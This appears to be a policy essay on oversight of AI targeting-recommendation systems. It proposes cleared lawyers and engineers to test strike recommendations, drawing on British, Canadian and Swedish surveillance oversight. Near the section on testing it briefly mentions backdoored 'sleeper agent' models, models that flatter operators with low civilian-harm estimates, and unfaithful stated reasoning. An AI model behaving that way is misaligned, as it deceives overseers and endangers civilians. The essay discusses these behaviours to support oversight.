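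### From intercepts to a ranked list

Armed forces call these products AI decision-support systems. They analyse intelligence and propose targets or plans, and a human formally decides whether to attack.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how a system that recommends targets might work. Analysts ask for targets in an area. The software combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by people living nearby, then displays a ranked list of targets with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to attack it, and the system matches available aircraft with suitable weapons. If the target is about to move, the analyst can ask for new options using only aircraft already nearby. If those options involve a bomb with a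 larger blast, the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the extra danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

Mistakes can enter an AI recommendation long before anyone reviews it. Suppose an army is looking for rockets, and its system ranks a warehouse fourth out of sixty sites, with a confidence of 74%. To produce that ranking, the software has translated a phone call, matched a nickname to a man, labelled some long shapes in a photograph as rocket tubes and combined the results. The approver sees the photograph and the percentage. If the tubes are irrigation pipes, the error occurred when the software labelled the photograph, and nobody has checked that label since.

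Chatbots may do part of this work. Staff might give a generative AI system on a classified network a list of possible targets, ask it to rank them, and then check the ranking, according to a defence official quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026).

### How far the United States has gone

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. The military has used it for targeting since at least 2019, when it helped in the operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of ISIS. By March 2026 every American regional command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to do the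 targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

The largest known use came in the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Bloomberg Government, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*, 2026). Senior officials said that Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). In June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated in a sworn court declaration that a government version of the commercial chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

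A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations event said there were over 13,000 strikes "with AI assistance" in about 38 days. That phrase could cover anything from proposing a target to summarising a weather report, so we can't tell from the number how many targets AI suggested.

On the first day of the war, a bomb hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. The New York Times reported that American investigators had found the United States responsible. Nobody has publicly blamed an AI error. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the latest reporting was that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, though the Pentagon had not published its findings. If that is right, somebody had already spotted the problem, and a tester would have helped only if the approver had been willing to listen.

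In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, which it has not published. Bloomberg obtained internal documents and reported on them in June. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that a human starts each action under the existing procedure, but that under the new doctrine AI systems could start some steps while a human supervises. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. Even so, if software starts the surveillance of a warehouse, an advocate testing the resulting recommendation will need to find out what triggered it.

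### The gap in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets, but not software that only recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways blame this omission on a mistaken belief that such software leaves human judgment intact.

A section of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to update its policies within a year to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, from planning and target development to the choice of weapon. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change."

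The updated policy would have to include "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability". These could help a tester a great deal, because she can't trace an input that nobody recorded. But the Pentagon would decide what is appropriate, the section gives no outsider a right to read the records, and it doesn't require the Pentagon to stop using any system in the meantime.

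The Senate's version is more detailed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also require training in how to question and override a system's output. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing two separate bills, one passed by the full House and one by the Senate committee.

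### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security summary of her 2025 book, the law professor and former White House lawyer Ashley Deeks argues that national security decisions were already a black box, because secrecy hides them from nearly everyone who might object. AI systems are also black boxes, because their users and even their programmers often cannot see how they reach a result. A secret programme that uses AI is therefore a double black box, in which outsiders cannot see the decision and the officials making it cannot fully understand it.

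A security clearance solves only the problem of secrecy for a special advocate. She can read the informant's report on Leila Haddad because a person wrote it in sentences, and she can ask an MI5 witness why the agency believed it, but she cannot cross-examine a neural network. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an extract from the book, describes how even the government's own lawyers struggle to learn which factors an algorithm weighs or what data a contractor trained it on. Influence passes to the engineers, who choose which outcomes the system should favour and may know little law.

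People can be opaque too. An analyst who has a bad feeling about a warehouse may be unable to explain it, and she cannot forget one report to find out whether she would still have the feeling. Software is easier to test in this respect, because an engineer with access to the system can remove the report from a copy and run it again.

But Clark points out that conventional planning involves many people with different kinds of expertise, who check one another as they go. When 20 people do the work of 2,000, there are fewer chances for someone to mention that the farmers in that town just received an irrigation grant.

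### Companies and allies as checks

Before she turned to AI, Deeks looked for new overseers of secret programmes in a 2020 law review article, "Secrecy Surrogates". The public cannot watch these programmes and depends on surrogates to do it, usually congressional committees, courts and whistleblowers. Deeks thought each of them provided only a limited check, so she proposed adding technology companies, foreign allies, and state and local governments. These new surrogates already see parts of secret programmes because the federal government needs their help, and they can withhold that help if they object.

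She now applies the idea to AI. A company that builds a system knows how it works, and an ally that fights alongside American forces will have some idea of which tools those forces use. She also wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk national security AI, and the executive to review such tools through a process like those Presidents Obama and Biden used for targeted killings. She admits no single measure would be enough.

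Companies have been a weak check so far. In February 2026, the Pentagon rejected safeguards that the AI company Anthropic had proposed for its contract, and Anthropic objected. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supplychain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. One supplier's refusal to sell has little effect if another will. Companies also want their products to look good, and Deeks herself cites reports of contractors who won business by describing unremarkable technology in military language.

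Allies may know less than she hopes. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, warns that Australian commanders must answer for AI target recommendations that they did not build or review and "cannot fully audit". An ally in that position can withdraw from an operation but can't say much about why a particular warehouse is on the target list.

Some former officials are less worried about the armed forces than Deeks is, although they were discussing the bills in Congress, not her book. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the last update of Directive 3000.09, told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it uses. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, wants Congress to oversee AI targeting but fears that needless restrictions would waste opportunities. They have a point,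 since armies have reason not to waste expensive missiles on harmless targets such as irrigation pipes, but that incentive is weaker when nobody checks afterward what was in the building.

The more basic limit is that surrogates mostly influence policy. A company can object to a type of use and an ally can object to a campaign, but someone still has to examine each individual target, such as the warehouse.

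### What a lawyer could check

A tester of a single recommendation would have five main things to find out.

| What to find out | What a cleared lawyer could do | What would need engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Where each input came from | Read the source records and question whoever collected the information | Recover the original if the system has merged or summarised it |
| Whether inputs share a source | Compare source codes, dates and details | Search thousands of reports for copies and paraphrases |
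| What contrary data the system left out | Suggest what to look for and judge what turns up | Establish which databases the system searched and what its filters removed |
| How the model did on similar cases | Read the test report and ask what it covered | Judge whether the test was sound, and run new ones |
| Whether the result changes without one input | Choose the input to remove | Remove it and rerun the system |

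This division of work is an inference from what special advocates do in court and how these systems operate. There are no results from a real trial to support it.

The lawyer's best opportunity is to challenge the sources. She would ask who said that rockets had arrived, how he knew, when he saw them and whether anyone was paying him. Special advocates ask the same questions about informants, and using AI changes nothing here unless the system has lost the answers. For example, it might store only a one-line summary of an ally's summary of a conversation. An engineer would then have to find the original, which the army may never have had.

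Training data is harder to trace, as Deeks explains, particularly when it belongs to a contractor. A lawyer would want to know whether the government collected any of it illegally. In a case like the warehouse, tracing the few reports and images that the system used that day is usually more urgent.

### One source or two

Suppose analysts initially think there is a 10% chance that the warehouse contains rockets, or odds of 1 to 9. They then receive two reports of a rocket delivery, one from the army's own intelligence agency and one from an ally. Each report is five times as likely to turn up if the rockets are there as if they aren't, so each multiplies the odds by 5.

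If the reports are independent, the calculation is:

1/9 × 5 × 5 = 25/9

Odds of 25 to 9 are a probability of 25/34, or about 74%, which is the figure on the approver's screen.

Now suppose that both reports come from the same lorry driver, who sells information to both agencies. Once we have heard his story from one agency, hearing it from the other tells us nothing new about the warehouse, so the odds go up only once:

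1/9 × 5 = 5/9

That is a probability of 5/14, or about 36%. An approver who refuses any strike below 50% should refuse this one, even though the wording of the reports has not changed.

Only someone who can see who spoke to each agency can tell whether the right figure is 74% or 36%. Reading the reports more carefully would not help, because they have different authors, dates and wording in both cases. An engineer who inspected the software would not find the answer, and neither would an approver who read everything on the screen.

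A rough assurance that the sources are probably different helps less than one might expect. Suppose that a report like this would arrive half the time if the rockets were there and a tenth of the time if they weren't, which fits the multiplier of 5. Two independent sources would both be wrong about an empty warehouse only one time in a hundred, but a single mistaken driver would produce two wrong reports one time in ten. If the tester starts out thinking that one source and two sources are equally likely, the probability of rockets is about 43%. This is well below 55%, the midpoint between the probabilities for one source and for two, because a single source is ten times as likely as two independent sources to produce a matching pair of false reports.

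People made this mistake long before AI. In 2005 a presidential commission reported that virtually all American intelligence about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons factories had come from one man, codenamed Curveball, who had invented it. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled another supporting source a fabricator but failed to recall his reporting. An AI system might make such errors more often, because it can collect the driver's story from an agency report, an ally's summary, an analyst's note and a social media post within seconds. It might also catch them if its designers made it look for shared origins.

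If each source had a code that stayed the same wherever his information went, the tester could see that source 4417 is behind both reports without learning the driver's name. Agencies guard the names of their sources more closely than almost anything else. Where there are no codes, an engineer could search for signs of copying, such as the same unusual misspelling of a street.

Allies might refuse to take part, because a shared code would reveal that two services employ the same man. The approver could then count their report and the army's own as one until the ally confirmed that it had a different source. This rule is cautious about killing people, but if the sources are independent, the approver will treat a 74% case as a 36% case and may leave the rockets where they are.

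### What the software never looked at

Special advocates already depend on the agency's own searches. Decision-support software adds another search, which might omit evidence without anybody meaning to hide it. The software may cover only three databases, drop anything more than a week old, or skip messages in a dialect it translates badly. Suppose a farmers' cooperative ordered 400 metres of irrigation pipe for delivery to the warehouse, and the invoice is in a scanned file the software can't read. The approver would see only genuine documents but wouldn't see the invoice.

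A lawyer might well think of irrigation pipes as an innocent explanation, especially if she had to write one for each piece of evidence. She could ask the agency to look for an invoice, but she could not tell from a blank result whether no invoice existed or the software had failed to open the file. An engineer could tell from the system's settings and logs, if the system keeps logs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require them.

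Asking the officials in charge may not be enough, even if they are honest. Deeks recalls that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked, even though they did not use AI, and so misdescribed them to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. She also cites the staff of an official commission on AI, to whom many government officials freely admitted in interviews that they did not understand basic AI concepts. The tester should therefore also question the engineers who set up a search.

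### Whether the test was about warehouses

Before relying on a system, an approver would want to know how often it had been right about similar targets. An overall average can be misleading. In early testing, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate in snow was only 30%. Those results are old and the system has changed a good deal, but they show why a lawyer should ask what a test covered. A model that is excellent at finding tanks in a desert may never have been tested on distinguishing rocket tubes from pipes in a farming town.

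She should also ask which version the engineers tested. The House committee's bill is meant to get new AI models onto the Pentagon's main platforms within 30 days of their public release. A new model may be better, but the test report in the tester's file might describe one that the army replaced last month.

The confidence figure needs a separate test. If the figure is accurate, about three-quarters of the sites scored near 74% should turn out to hold what the system expected. An engineer could check this against past cases, but only if somebody recorded what was at each site. The empty box in Britain's Yemen database shows that a tester can't assume anybody did. Sites that the army bombed from the air and never visited would be difficult to check.

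Elissa Slotkin's Senate bill would have allowed exceptions to its ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than a trained human's. An approver could apply the same comparison to decision-support systems, but would still have to specify which errors count, because missing a rocket store and bombing a pipe store harm very different people.

Some faults might go undetected even with all this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe experiments with "sleeper agents", models that somebody has tampered with so that they behave normally in tests but differently when a trigger appears. They also warn of models that give operators the answers they want, such as low estimates of civilian harm. A lawyer could not detect a sleeper agent from a good test report, and an engineer might miss it too.

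### Taking one report away

The most direct way to find out whether a recommendation depends on the driver's report is to run the system without it. The engineer would need a copy of the model and its data exactly as they were when the warehouse appeared on the list. She would first rerun the system unchanged, perhaps fifty times, because generative models can give a different answer each time. Then she would remove the report and run the system fifty more times. If the warehouse was in the top ten in 48 of the first fifty runs but only 9 of the second fifty, the recommendation depends heavily on the report.

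Removing a single report can give a misleading result. Suppose the system has correctly worked out that both reports come from the driver, so its confidence is 36%. If the engineer removes only the report from the army's own agency, the figure stays at 36%, because the ally's report still contains the driver's story. That report then looks unnecessary, even though the recommendation depends on the driver. To test that dependence, she has to remove everything that came from him, which lowers the figure to 10%.

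If the system treats the reports as independent, removing one lowers the figure from 74% to 36%, whether or not they really are independent. The experiment therefore shows how the system uses the reports, but not whether it was right to count them separately. To check that, the engineer with the running system still needs the lawyer with the source records.

A tester would want to read the model's stated reasons, which might mention the driver or show that the system had confused two warehouses. But they can't replace the experiment, because a model can write a sensible explanation that leaves out what actually produced its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon keep each system's reasoning in a form people can read. They also ask that the reasoning be faithful, and rerunning the system is one way to check that it is.

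Agencies and suppliers could object to this access because spies could steal a tester's copy, and a company may not want an outsider studying its model. Keeping the copy on the army's own classified network, and letting the engineer run it there without taking it away, would address much of both concerns. The experiment is impossible if the supplier replaced the old version overnight and nobody saved it, so a rule requiring the army to save the version behind every recommendation would matter more than a general right to inspect the system. The rule would not guarantee enough time to test the saved version, and critics at a September hearing in Washington already feared that AI targeting was moving faster than human checks (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

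### Engineers with clearance

Britain already gives technical experts access to secret work to help a watchdog. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose office inspected MI5's file on Agent X, to have a Technology Advisory Panel. The panel advises the commissioner and ministers on how changes in technology affect surveillance powers and how to use those powers with less intrusion into privacy. Its first chair was the statistician Sir Bernard Silverman.

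The panel shows that a government can find independent scientists, clear them and let them advise on secret methods. It advises on how a technology affects surveillance in general, whereas the tester's engineer would have to work on one recommendation. It was not set up to help special advocates argue a case, and it has no role in choosing military targets. An office of testers could recruit people in the same way, but they would have to be on duty when recommendations arrived.

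The backgrounds of an advocate's technical experts would also matter. Many of the people who understand a system like Maven have worked for its supplier or for the armed forces, and may want to do so again. Someone on loan from the supplier would be a poor choice to report a flaw in its software, such as an inability to read invoices. Choosing engineers who have built comparable systems elsewhere would help, although they would take longer to learn Maven.

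The public record shows no attempt to use a special advocate, with or without an engineer, to test an AI recommendation before a strike, though one may have been made in secret. Just Security's survey of the military AI bills before the Senate describes proposals for training, testing, record-keeping, human control and bans, but no security-cleared outsider who would argue against a particular recommendation. Military lawyers come closest to that role. They can read the secret evidence and tell a commander that a strike would be unlawful, but their job is to advise the commander, and nothing obliges them to look for evidence that undercuts the recommendation.

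The case for such a tester rests on inference. Intelligence analysts compare sources and engineers rerun models without particular inputs, so each part of the job is possible. Nobody knows whether a small team could do all of it inside an army, or whether it would catch enough mistakes to justify the delay. An army could start by giving a lawyer and an engineer the files on old strikes, but not the outcomes. It could then count how many mistakes they caught and how many sound strikes they would have stopped.

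## Could such an advocate stop an action in time?

Testing a lawyer and an engineer on old strike files would show whether they can find mistakes, but not whether they can find them before the aircraft takes off. Special advocates and amici offer little guidance on timing because they only make arguments for someone else to decide on, often months later. A few other bodies read secret material and can refuse permission before the state acts. They deal with surveillance, not force, but they have had to work out what happens when there is no time to use a veto.

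### Britain's judicial commissioners

Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a British minister who wants to intercept someone's calls normally needs approval from a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge. The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions that the warrant is necessary and proportionate, using the principles a court applies when it reviews a government decision. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the judicial commissioners, to decide instead.

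The commissioners rarely refuse an application. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), which has the latest figures, they refused one of the 3,059 warrants they considered for targeted interception and eight of the 3,036 for hacking particular phones and computers. Their other four refusals that year concerned a bulk dataset and requests to keep lawyers' confidential material. They asked for more information in 93 cases and then approved most of those applications, some after the applicant had revised them.

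IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* attributes the low number to careful applications and rigorous commissioners. That could be right, since an agency that knows a judge will read its application has a reason to drop a weak one. But we would see the same figures if the commissioners trusted the agencies too much. No lawyer argues for the target, and the commissioner reviews the minister's reasoning without investigating whether an informant told the truth.

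If a minister thinks a warrant is urgent, it can take effect before a commissioner approves it. A commissioner must then decide by the end of the third working day after the minister issued it, so a warrant issued on a Friday may run until Wednesday night. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends, the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can, and the commissioner may order it to destroy what it collected. Anything the agency did before the warrant ended remains lawful.

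Ministers and police chiefs use this procedure fairly often. In 2024 it accounted for 264 of the 3,058 approved interception warrants (9%) and 565 of the 3,028 approved hacking warrants (19%). Late review makes some sense for surveillance, because an agency can delete a recording, but if an army bombed a warehouse on Friday, a refusal the following Wednesday would come too late to save anyone inside.

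Even a commissioner with a veto can have trouble seeing the evidence. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner certain documents, the first time any public authority had done so. The commissioner challenged the decision and got the documents in September 2024.

### Canada's Intelligence Commissioner

Canada's equivalent, the Intelligence Commissioner, makes far fewer decisions because each one covers a whole category of activity. According to *What the overseer saw* (2026), a post on the Canadian intelligence blog Lux Ex Umbra, a ministerial authorization can last up to twelve months and takes effect only if the commissioner, Simon Noël, approves it.

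The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026) records that Noël received 14 authorizations in 2025 and approved 13 in full and one in part. The partly approved authorization listed nine classes of normally illegal acts that intelligence officers and their sources could commit. Noël approved the eight that were the same as in earlier years. He refused the new one because the minister had not explained how some of the acts would stay within the legal limits, or considered their effect on institutions such as universities and the press.

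He can also grant approval for less time than an agency wants. In 2024 the intelligence service asked to keep a foreign dataset for five years but had not given him information about an earlier breach of the rules. He allowed one year. The service supplied the missing information when it applied to renew in 2025. An approver of force could likewise grant a shorter approval for using a data source that has produced one unexplained error.

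This arrangement needs few staff. The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner had the equivalent of 4.5 full-time employees and met all its legal deadlines, according to its *2024-2025 Departmental Results Report*. In *The Intelligence Commissioner's lock and key*, Wark approves of the commissioner's narrow job, which is to check that decision-makers got it right without a laborious search through the files. Anyone testing a decision to use force would need that search, because a minister's reasons can be sensible and still rest on a false report.

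Noël also cannot demand secret Cabinet papers, even if the minister relied on them. He says he cannot fully assess whether a decision was reasonable without seeing what it was based on.

### Sweden's privacy representatives

Sweden has both a veto and a representative for the people affected. Its signals intelligence agency, the FRA, needs a permit from a special court, Försvarsunderrättelsedomstolen. According to the court's annual report, *Årsredovisning avseende år 2025*, its president and two expert members decide each application, and one of about six privacy representatives takes part. The representatives look after the interests of individuals in general, so none has a client.

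The government appoints the representatives, who are current or former advocates or former judges, for up to four years. They are therefore available when an application arrives, whereas a British special advocate must be appointed and checked for taint in each new case. An office testing force recommendations would also need people on standby.

The court can still hold a hearing without a representative if delay would seriously endanger the purpose of the application, under an amendment titled *Lag om ändring i lagen (2009:966) om Försvarsunderrättelsedomstol* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026). Since August 2026, the court's president has also been able to act alone in approving simple additions to an existing permit, such as a search term that does not point directly to a particular person. In both situations, the court tells a representative afterwards. A later amendment will rename the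 court the Intelligence Court in January 2027.

In the most urgent cases, the head of the FRA, Sweden's signals intelligence agency, can issue a permit. The European Court of Human Rights noted in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* that the agency must report this immediately to Sweden's Foreign Intelligence Court, which can revoke or change the permit.

We cannot say how much difference the representatives make, because the court's case figures are secret. The court has four full-time employees, which it considers the minimum, and says that illness and holidays leave it vulnerable.

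The arrangement also stops in a war. Under Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om signalspaning i försvarsunderrättelseverksamhet i krig eller krigsfara* (2026), in force since August, an official at the FRA itself grants the permits if Sweden is at war, and inspectors check them only after the emergency ends. The government can also apply these rules when there is a danger of war, but they lapse unless parliament approves.

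The Swedish government argued in its bill that no other body could replace the court if an attack stopped the court from working. Adding enough members to guarantee that it could keep working would mean sharing the secrets with many more people. The government also rejected relying on the existing urgent procedure, because that might create the appearance of a court review that never took place. The Swedish Defence University, consulted on an inquiry's earlier version of the proposal, had objected that the inquiry had not adequately shown why the safeguards had to be removed.

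The government did openly acknowledge the danger of a review that exists only on paper. But an army uses most of its force in wartime, so a tester whose office closes when a war starts would be almost useless. The office would need deputies, a protected building and a backup system from the beginning.

### The drone-court debate

In early 2013, after the leak of a Justice Department paper about killing American citizens abroad, Americans argued about putting a similar veto on targeted killing. Politicians from both parties suggested a "drone court" modelled on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. A judge would read the secret evidence against a person and decide whether the government could put him on a list of targets.

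Jeh Johnson, formerly the Pentagon's top lawyer, weighed the idea of a drone court in a March 2013 speech (*A “Drone Court”*). He thought judges' reputation for independence would make drone killings more credible at home and abroad, and that some officials would welcome a judge's approval, but he warned against expecting too much. William Banks, a national security law expert quoted in Hot Air's *Do we need a court to vet drone strikes?* (2013), pointed out that the process would still be secret and the target would have nobody to represent him.

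An opponent with security clearance would partly answer Banks. Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general under President Obama, proposed something similar in The New York Times. According to Goldsmith (2013), in *Neal Katyal on a Drone “National Security Court” Within the Executive Branch*, expert lawyers inside the executive would argue both sides, a panel of the president's most senior security advisers would decide in writing, and the president could overrule them. Congress's intelligence committees would receive the decisions later, as Reason's *Former Obama Officials Call for More Targeted Killing Oversight* reports.

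Katyal wanted the lawyers to swap sides every few years, as military lawyers do, so that they learned the work and understood both positions. They would then be better-informed opponents than an outsider whom a court called in twice a year. But a lawyer who will be arguing for strikes next year has a reason not to annoy the people who want them. The panel would have a similar problem, since the president's advisers may have helped to plan the strike they are judging.

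Katyal preferred an internal court partly because he thought targeting was too "fast-moving and protean" for federal judges, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. The Weaker Party (2013) also quotes him as saying that judges lack security expertise, mostly handle domestic matters and usually rule after the event. Judges have themselves shown some reluctance to intervene. When Anwar al-Aulaqi's father tried to stop the government from killing his son, Judge Bates held that the decision belonged to the political branches.

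That case is also the best reply to the argument about speed. Reason recounts that Katyal's critics pointed out that the government had been after al-Aulaqi for months, long enough for his father to go to court. A tester would have had plenty of time to examine whether he was planning attacks, but much less to find out who else was in his car on the day of the strike. The two questions need separate tests, and an army should not skip the first test because the second is urgent.

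Supporters of a drone court wanted an exception for emergencies. Opinio Juris' *These Aren't the Courts We're Looking For* (2013) pointed out that this could leave the court with very little to do, because self-defence is supposed to be a response to an imminent attack. The leaked paper treated any leader continually involved in planning attacks as an imminent threat. If an emergency exception used the same definition, it would cover nearly everyone on the list.

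Another objection was that a judge who could block strikes on foreign enemies would unconstitutionally take over the president's role as commander in chief. Senator Angus King thought the court would be constitutional only if it dealt with American citizens, but most targets are foreigners. Katyal's plan avoids the objection because the president has the last word. An approver's veto can also avoid it if the veto comes from the armed forces' own rules. Commanders already follow rules about which officer must consent to a strike, and a president who can make such a rule can also require a test before that officer agrees.

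Vladeck (2013), in *Why a "Drone Court" Won't Work*, preferred lawsuits after the strike, even for nominal damages. An award of one dollar would be enough to establish that a killing was unlawful. A dead man's family could hire a lawyer and explain what he had been doing that day. The judge would have months to decide and would be reviewing a past act, as judges normally do.

The government would probably try to stop such a case before anyone tested the evidence, as it did when Bilal Abdul Kareem sued. Vladeck (2014) observed that in the first years after the September 11 attacks, the government argued in court that its policies could not be reviewed at least as much as it argued that they were lawful. Congress would have to remove some of those barriers to review. A lawsuit also depends on somebody knowing which country dropped the bomb.

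### How many testers, and how many mistakes

Suppose an army's software produces 100 force recommendations a day and a tester needs two hours for each. Nobody has timed this work, so the two hours is a guess.

100 × 2 hours = 200 hours

200 ÷ 8 hours = 25 advocates

That is 25 people on duty every day. If each works five days a week, the office needs 35 before allowing for holidays and illness, or 70 if every lawyer works with an engineer. An army could afford this, but finding 35 independent lawyers with top clearance would be difficult.

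Recommendations also arrive unevenly. If 40 appear at once, the 25 advocates start on 25 of them, and the other 15 wait two hours for an advocate. American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, and testing those within a day would have taken 250 advocates.

Many targets in an opening attack are fixed sites that planners probably chose long before. Seven testers could check the whole list if they received it 40 working days early. They would also need to do a quick second check just before the attack, because a building's use can change in that time. The school in Minab, for example, was reportedly bombed because of outdated intelligence.

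Random sampling needs far fewer people. Suppose each recommendation has a 5% chance of selection, independently of the others. The office would then test about five a day, or ten hours' work. If 20 recommendations are faulty, the chance that the testers examine at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Examining a faulty recommendation doesn't guarantee that they notice the fault. If they find it half the time, each faulty recommendation has a 2.5% chance of detection, and the chance of detecting at least one is:

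1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

These percentages make sampling sound more protective than it is. On average, the testers would catch only 0.5 of the 20 faulty recommendations. Testing every recommendation with the same skill would catch ten. To have a 90% chance of catching at least one, they would need to test about 22% of recommendations, which would take six advocates a day.

Sampling is more useful when the faults share a cause that the testers can shut down. If a software update made the system label irrigation pipes as rocket tubes, for example, catching one mistake could stop all the later ones. But if the testers had a 2.5% chance of detecting each mistake, the army would receive an average of 39 faulty recommendations before they caught one.

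### Four ways to build the veto

An army could have a security-cleared advocate test every planned action, test each data source and model before use, check a random sample, or review strikes afterwards. No army is known to have written such rules, so the table shows one possible version of each.

| Design | Who holds the veto | If the agency refuses the test | If time runs out | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
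| Test every planned action | The approver, who needs the tester's report before consenting | No strike | No strike | Responses to an attack that has begun or is about to |
| Test each source and model before use | A commissioner outside the agency, who licenses them | No licence | The old licence expires and nobody may rely on the source or model | Information from a new source in an emergency, and one-off mistakes by licensed sources and models |
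| Sample at random, with power to suspend | The approver for the sampled strike, and the head of the testing office for the source or model behind it | The head suspends the source or model | The sampled strike waits | Emergencies, and every recommendation that nobody selected |
| Review afterwards | Nobody | The court can assume that the family's account is true | The strike has already happened | Everything, until the review |

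A rule that every action must be tested gives the person in the building the most protection, but it is also the easiest rule to evade by calling actions urgent. The British hacking figures suggest that a broad exception could cover a fifth of cases even when nobody is abusing it. The rules should therefore define an emergency as a case where people are likely to be killed before the tester can finish. A target about to drive away does not meet that definition, although letting him go may lead to deaths later if he makes bombs.

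The officer who declares an emergency should also have to sign the declaration, and a tester should examine the case within a day. A finding against the strike after it has happened cannot undo it, but the officer could lose the power to declare another emergency. In Katyal's plan the president could overrule the panel, and an army might want a similar power for its most senior commander. This power would weaken the veto less if each use were reported in writing to a legislative committee.

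The Canadian approach is to license sources and models. This allows the slow work to be done before an aircraft is waiting for a decision, and one test can support thousands of recommendations. A commissioner could license a model only for recognising tanks in deserts. However, a licence cannot show whether a reliable source has confused two warehouses that morning, or whether two licensed sources got their information from the same person. Suppliers also update software constantly, so the commissioner would have to decide which updates need a new test.

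Sampling would catch some of those mistakes and keep agencies careful, provided they cannot predict which cases the testers will choose. Agencies must not be able to withdraw a case by declaring an emergency after they learn it was selected. If a sampled strike can't wait, it can go ahead, but the testers should examine it afterwards and add another case to the sample. The power to suspend can also do harm, because testers who are wrong about a source that supports forty recommendations may stop forty sound strikes.

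Review after a strike is the only one of the four designs that can cover every emergency. It can also use evidence nobody had before the strike, such as what was found in the rubble. It comes too late to protect the people in the first building, but the commissioner can use its findings to decide which licences to withdraw, and the testers can use them to decide where to sample more heavily. The designs work better together, with full tests for planned strikes on fixed sites and later review for any strike that had to skip them.

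### Ignoring what nobody has tested

Each design can leave the approver with some evidence that nobody has challenged. Under a stricter rule, an input would not count towards approval unless a cleared opponent had tested it. Section 8 of the 2013 Act can bar the British government from relying on material it will not disclose, and the American removal court can end a case that lacks an adequate summary. The stricter rule would go further, because it would also cover evidence that an agency is willing to hand over but nobody has had time to examine.

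An input should count as "tested" once an opposing advocate has read it, questioned someone who knows where it came from and reported to the approver. She should not have to agree with it, because she would then be deciding the facts herself. The approver would still choose how much weight to give an input she had criticised.

The rule should also restrict only approvals. The approver must be free to refuse because of an untested report that children sleep in the warehouse. Otherwise an agency could suppress an inconvenient warning by withholding it from the tester.

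In the warehouse example, the chance of rockets was 74% if the army's report and the ally's came from different people. If the ally won't let anyone ask about its source, the approver would count only the army's report, once a tester had examined it. The chance would then be 36%, and with a 50% threshold the approver would refuse the strike. An engineer would have to run the system again without the ally's report, because the approver couldn't mentally subtract that report's effect from the software's score.

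One objection is that ignoring relevant evidence makes decisions worse, and that an approver could instead give untested evidence less weight. If the approver thinks one source is as likely as two, the right figure is about 43%, so ignoring the ally's report changes the figure slightly but doesn't change the decision. But if the approver has good reason to be 90% sure that there are two sources, the figure is about 62%. The rule would then stop a strike that the evidence supports, and the rockets might kill people the next day.

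But an approver who hasn't had the sources tested will often have no good reason to be 90% sure. Agencies will say they are confident, as MI5 was when it told the special advocates it had no notes. The rule also gives an agency a reason to bring its evidence to the testers early, because evidence it holds back can't help get a strike approved. An approver who only discounts untested reports gives the agency a weaker reason to do so, and the agency could make up for the discount by sending more untested reports.

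That incentive has no effect when the evidence could not have arrived earlier. If soldiers intercept a call at 2.10 saying that a truck bomb will leave at 2.30, nobody withheld the call from the testers. A commander who ignored it because of a testing rule would be answerable for the deaths, and few commanders would obey such a rule for long. The emergency exception has to cover this call, although an intercepted call can also be a trick.

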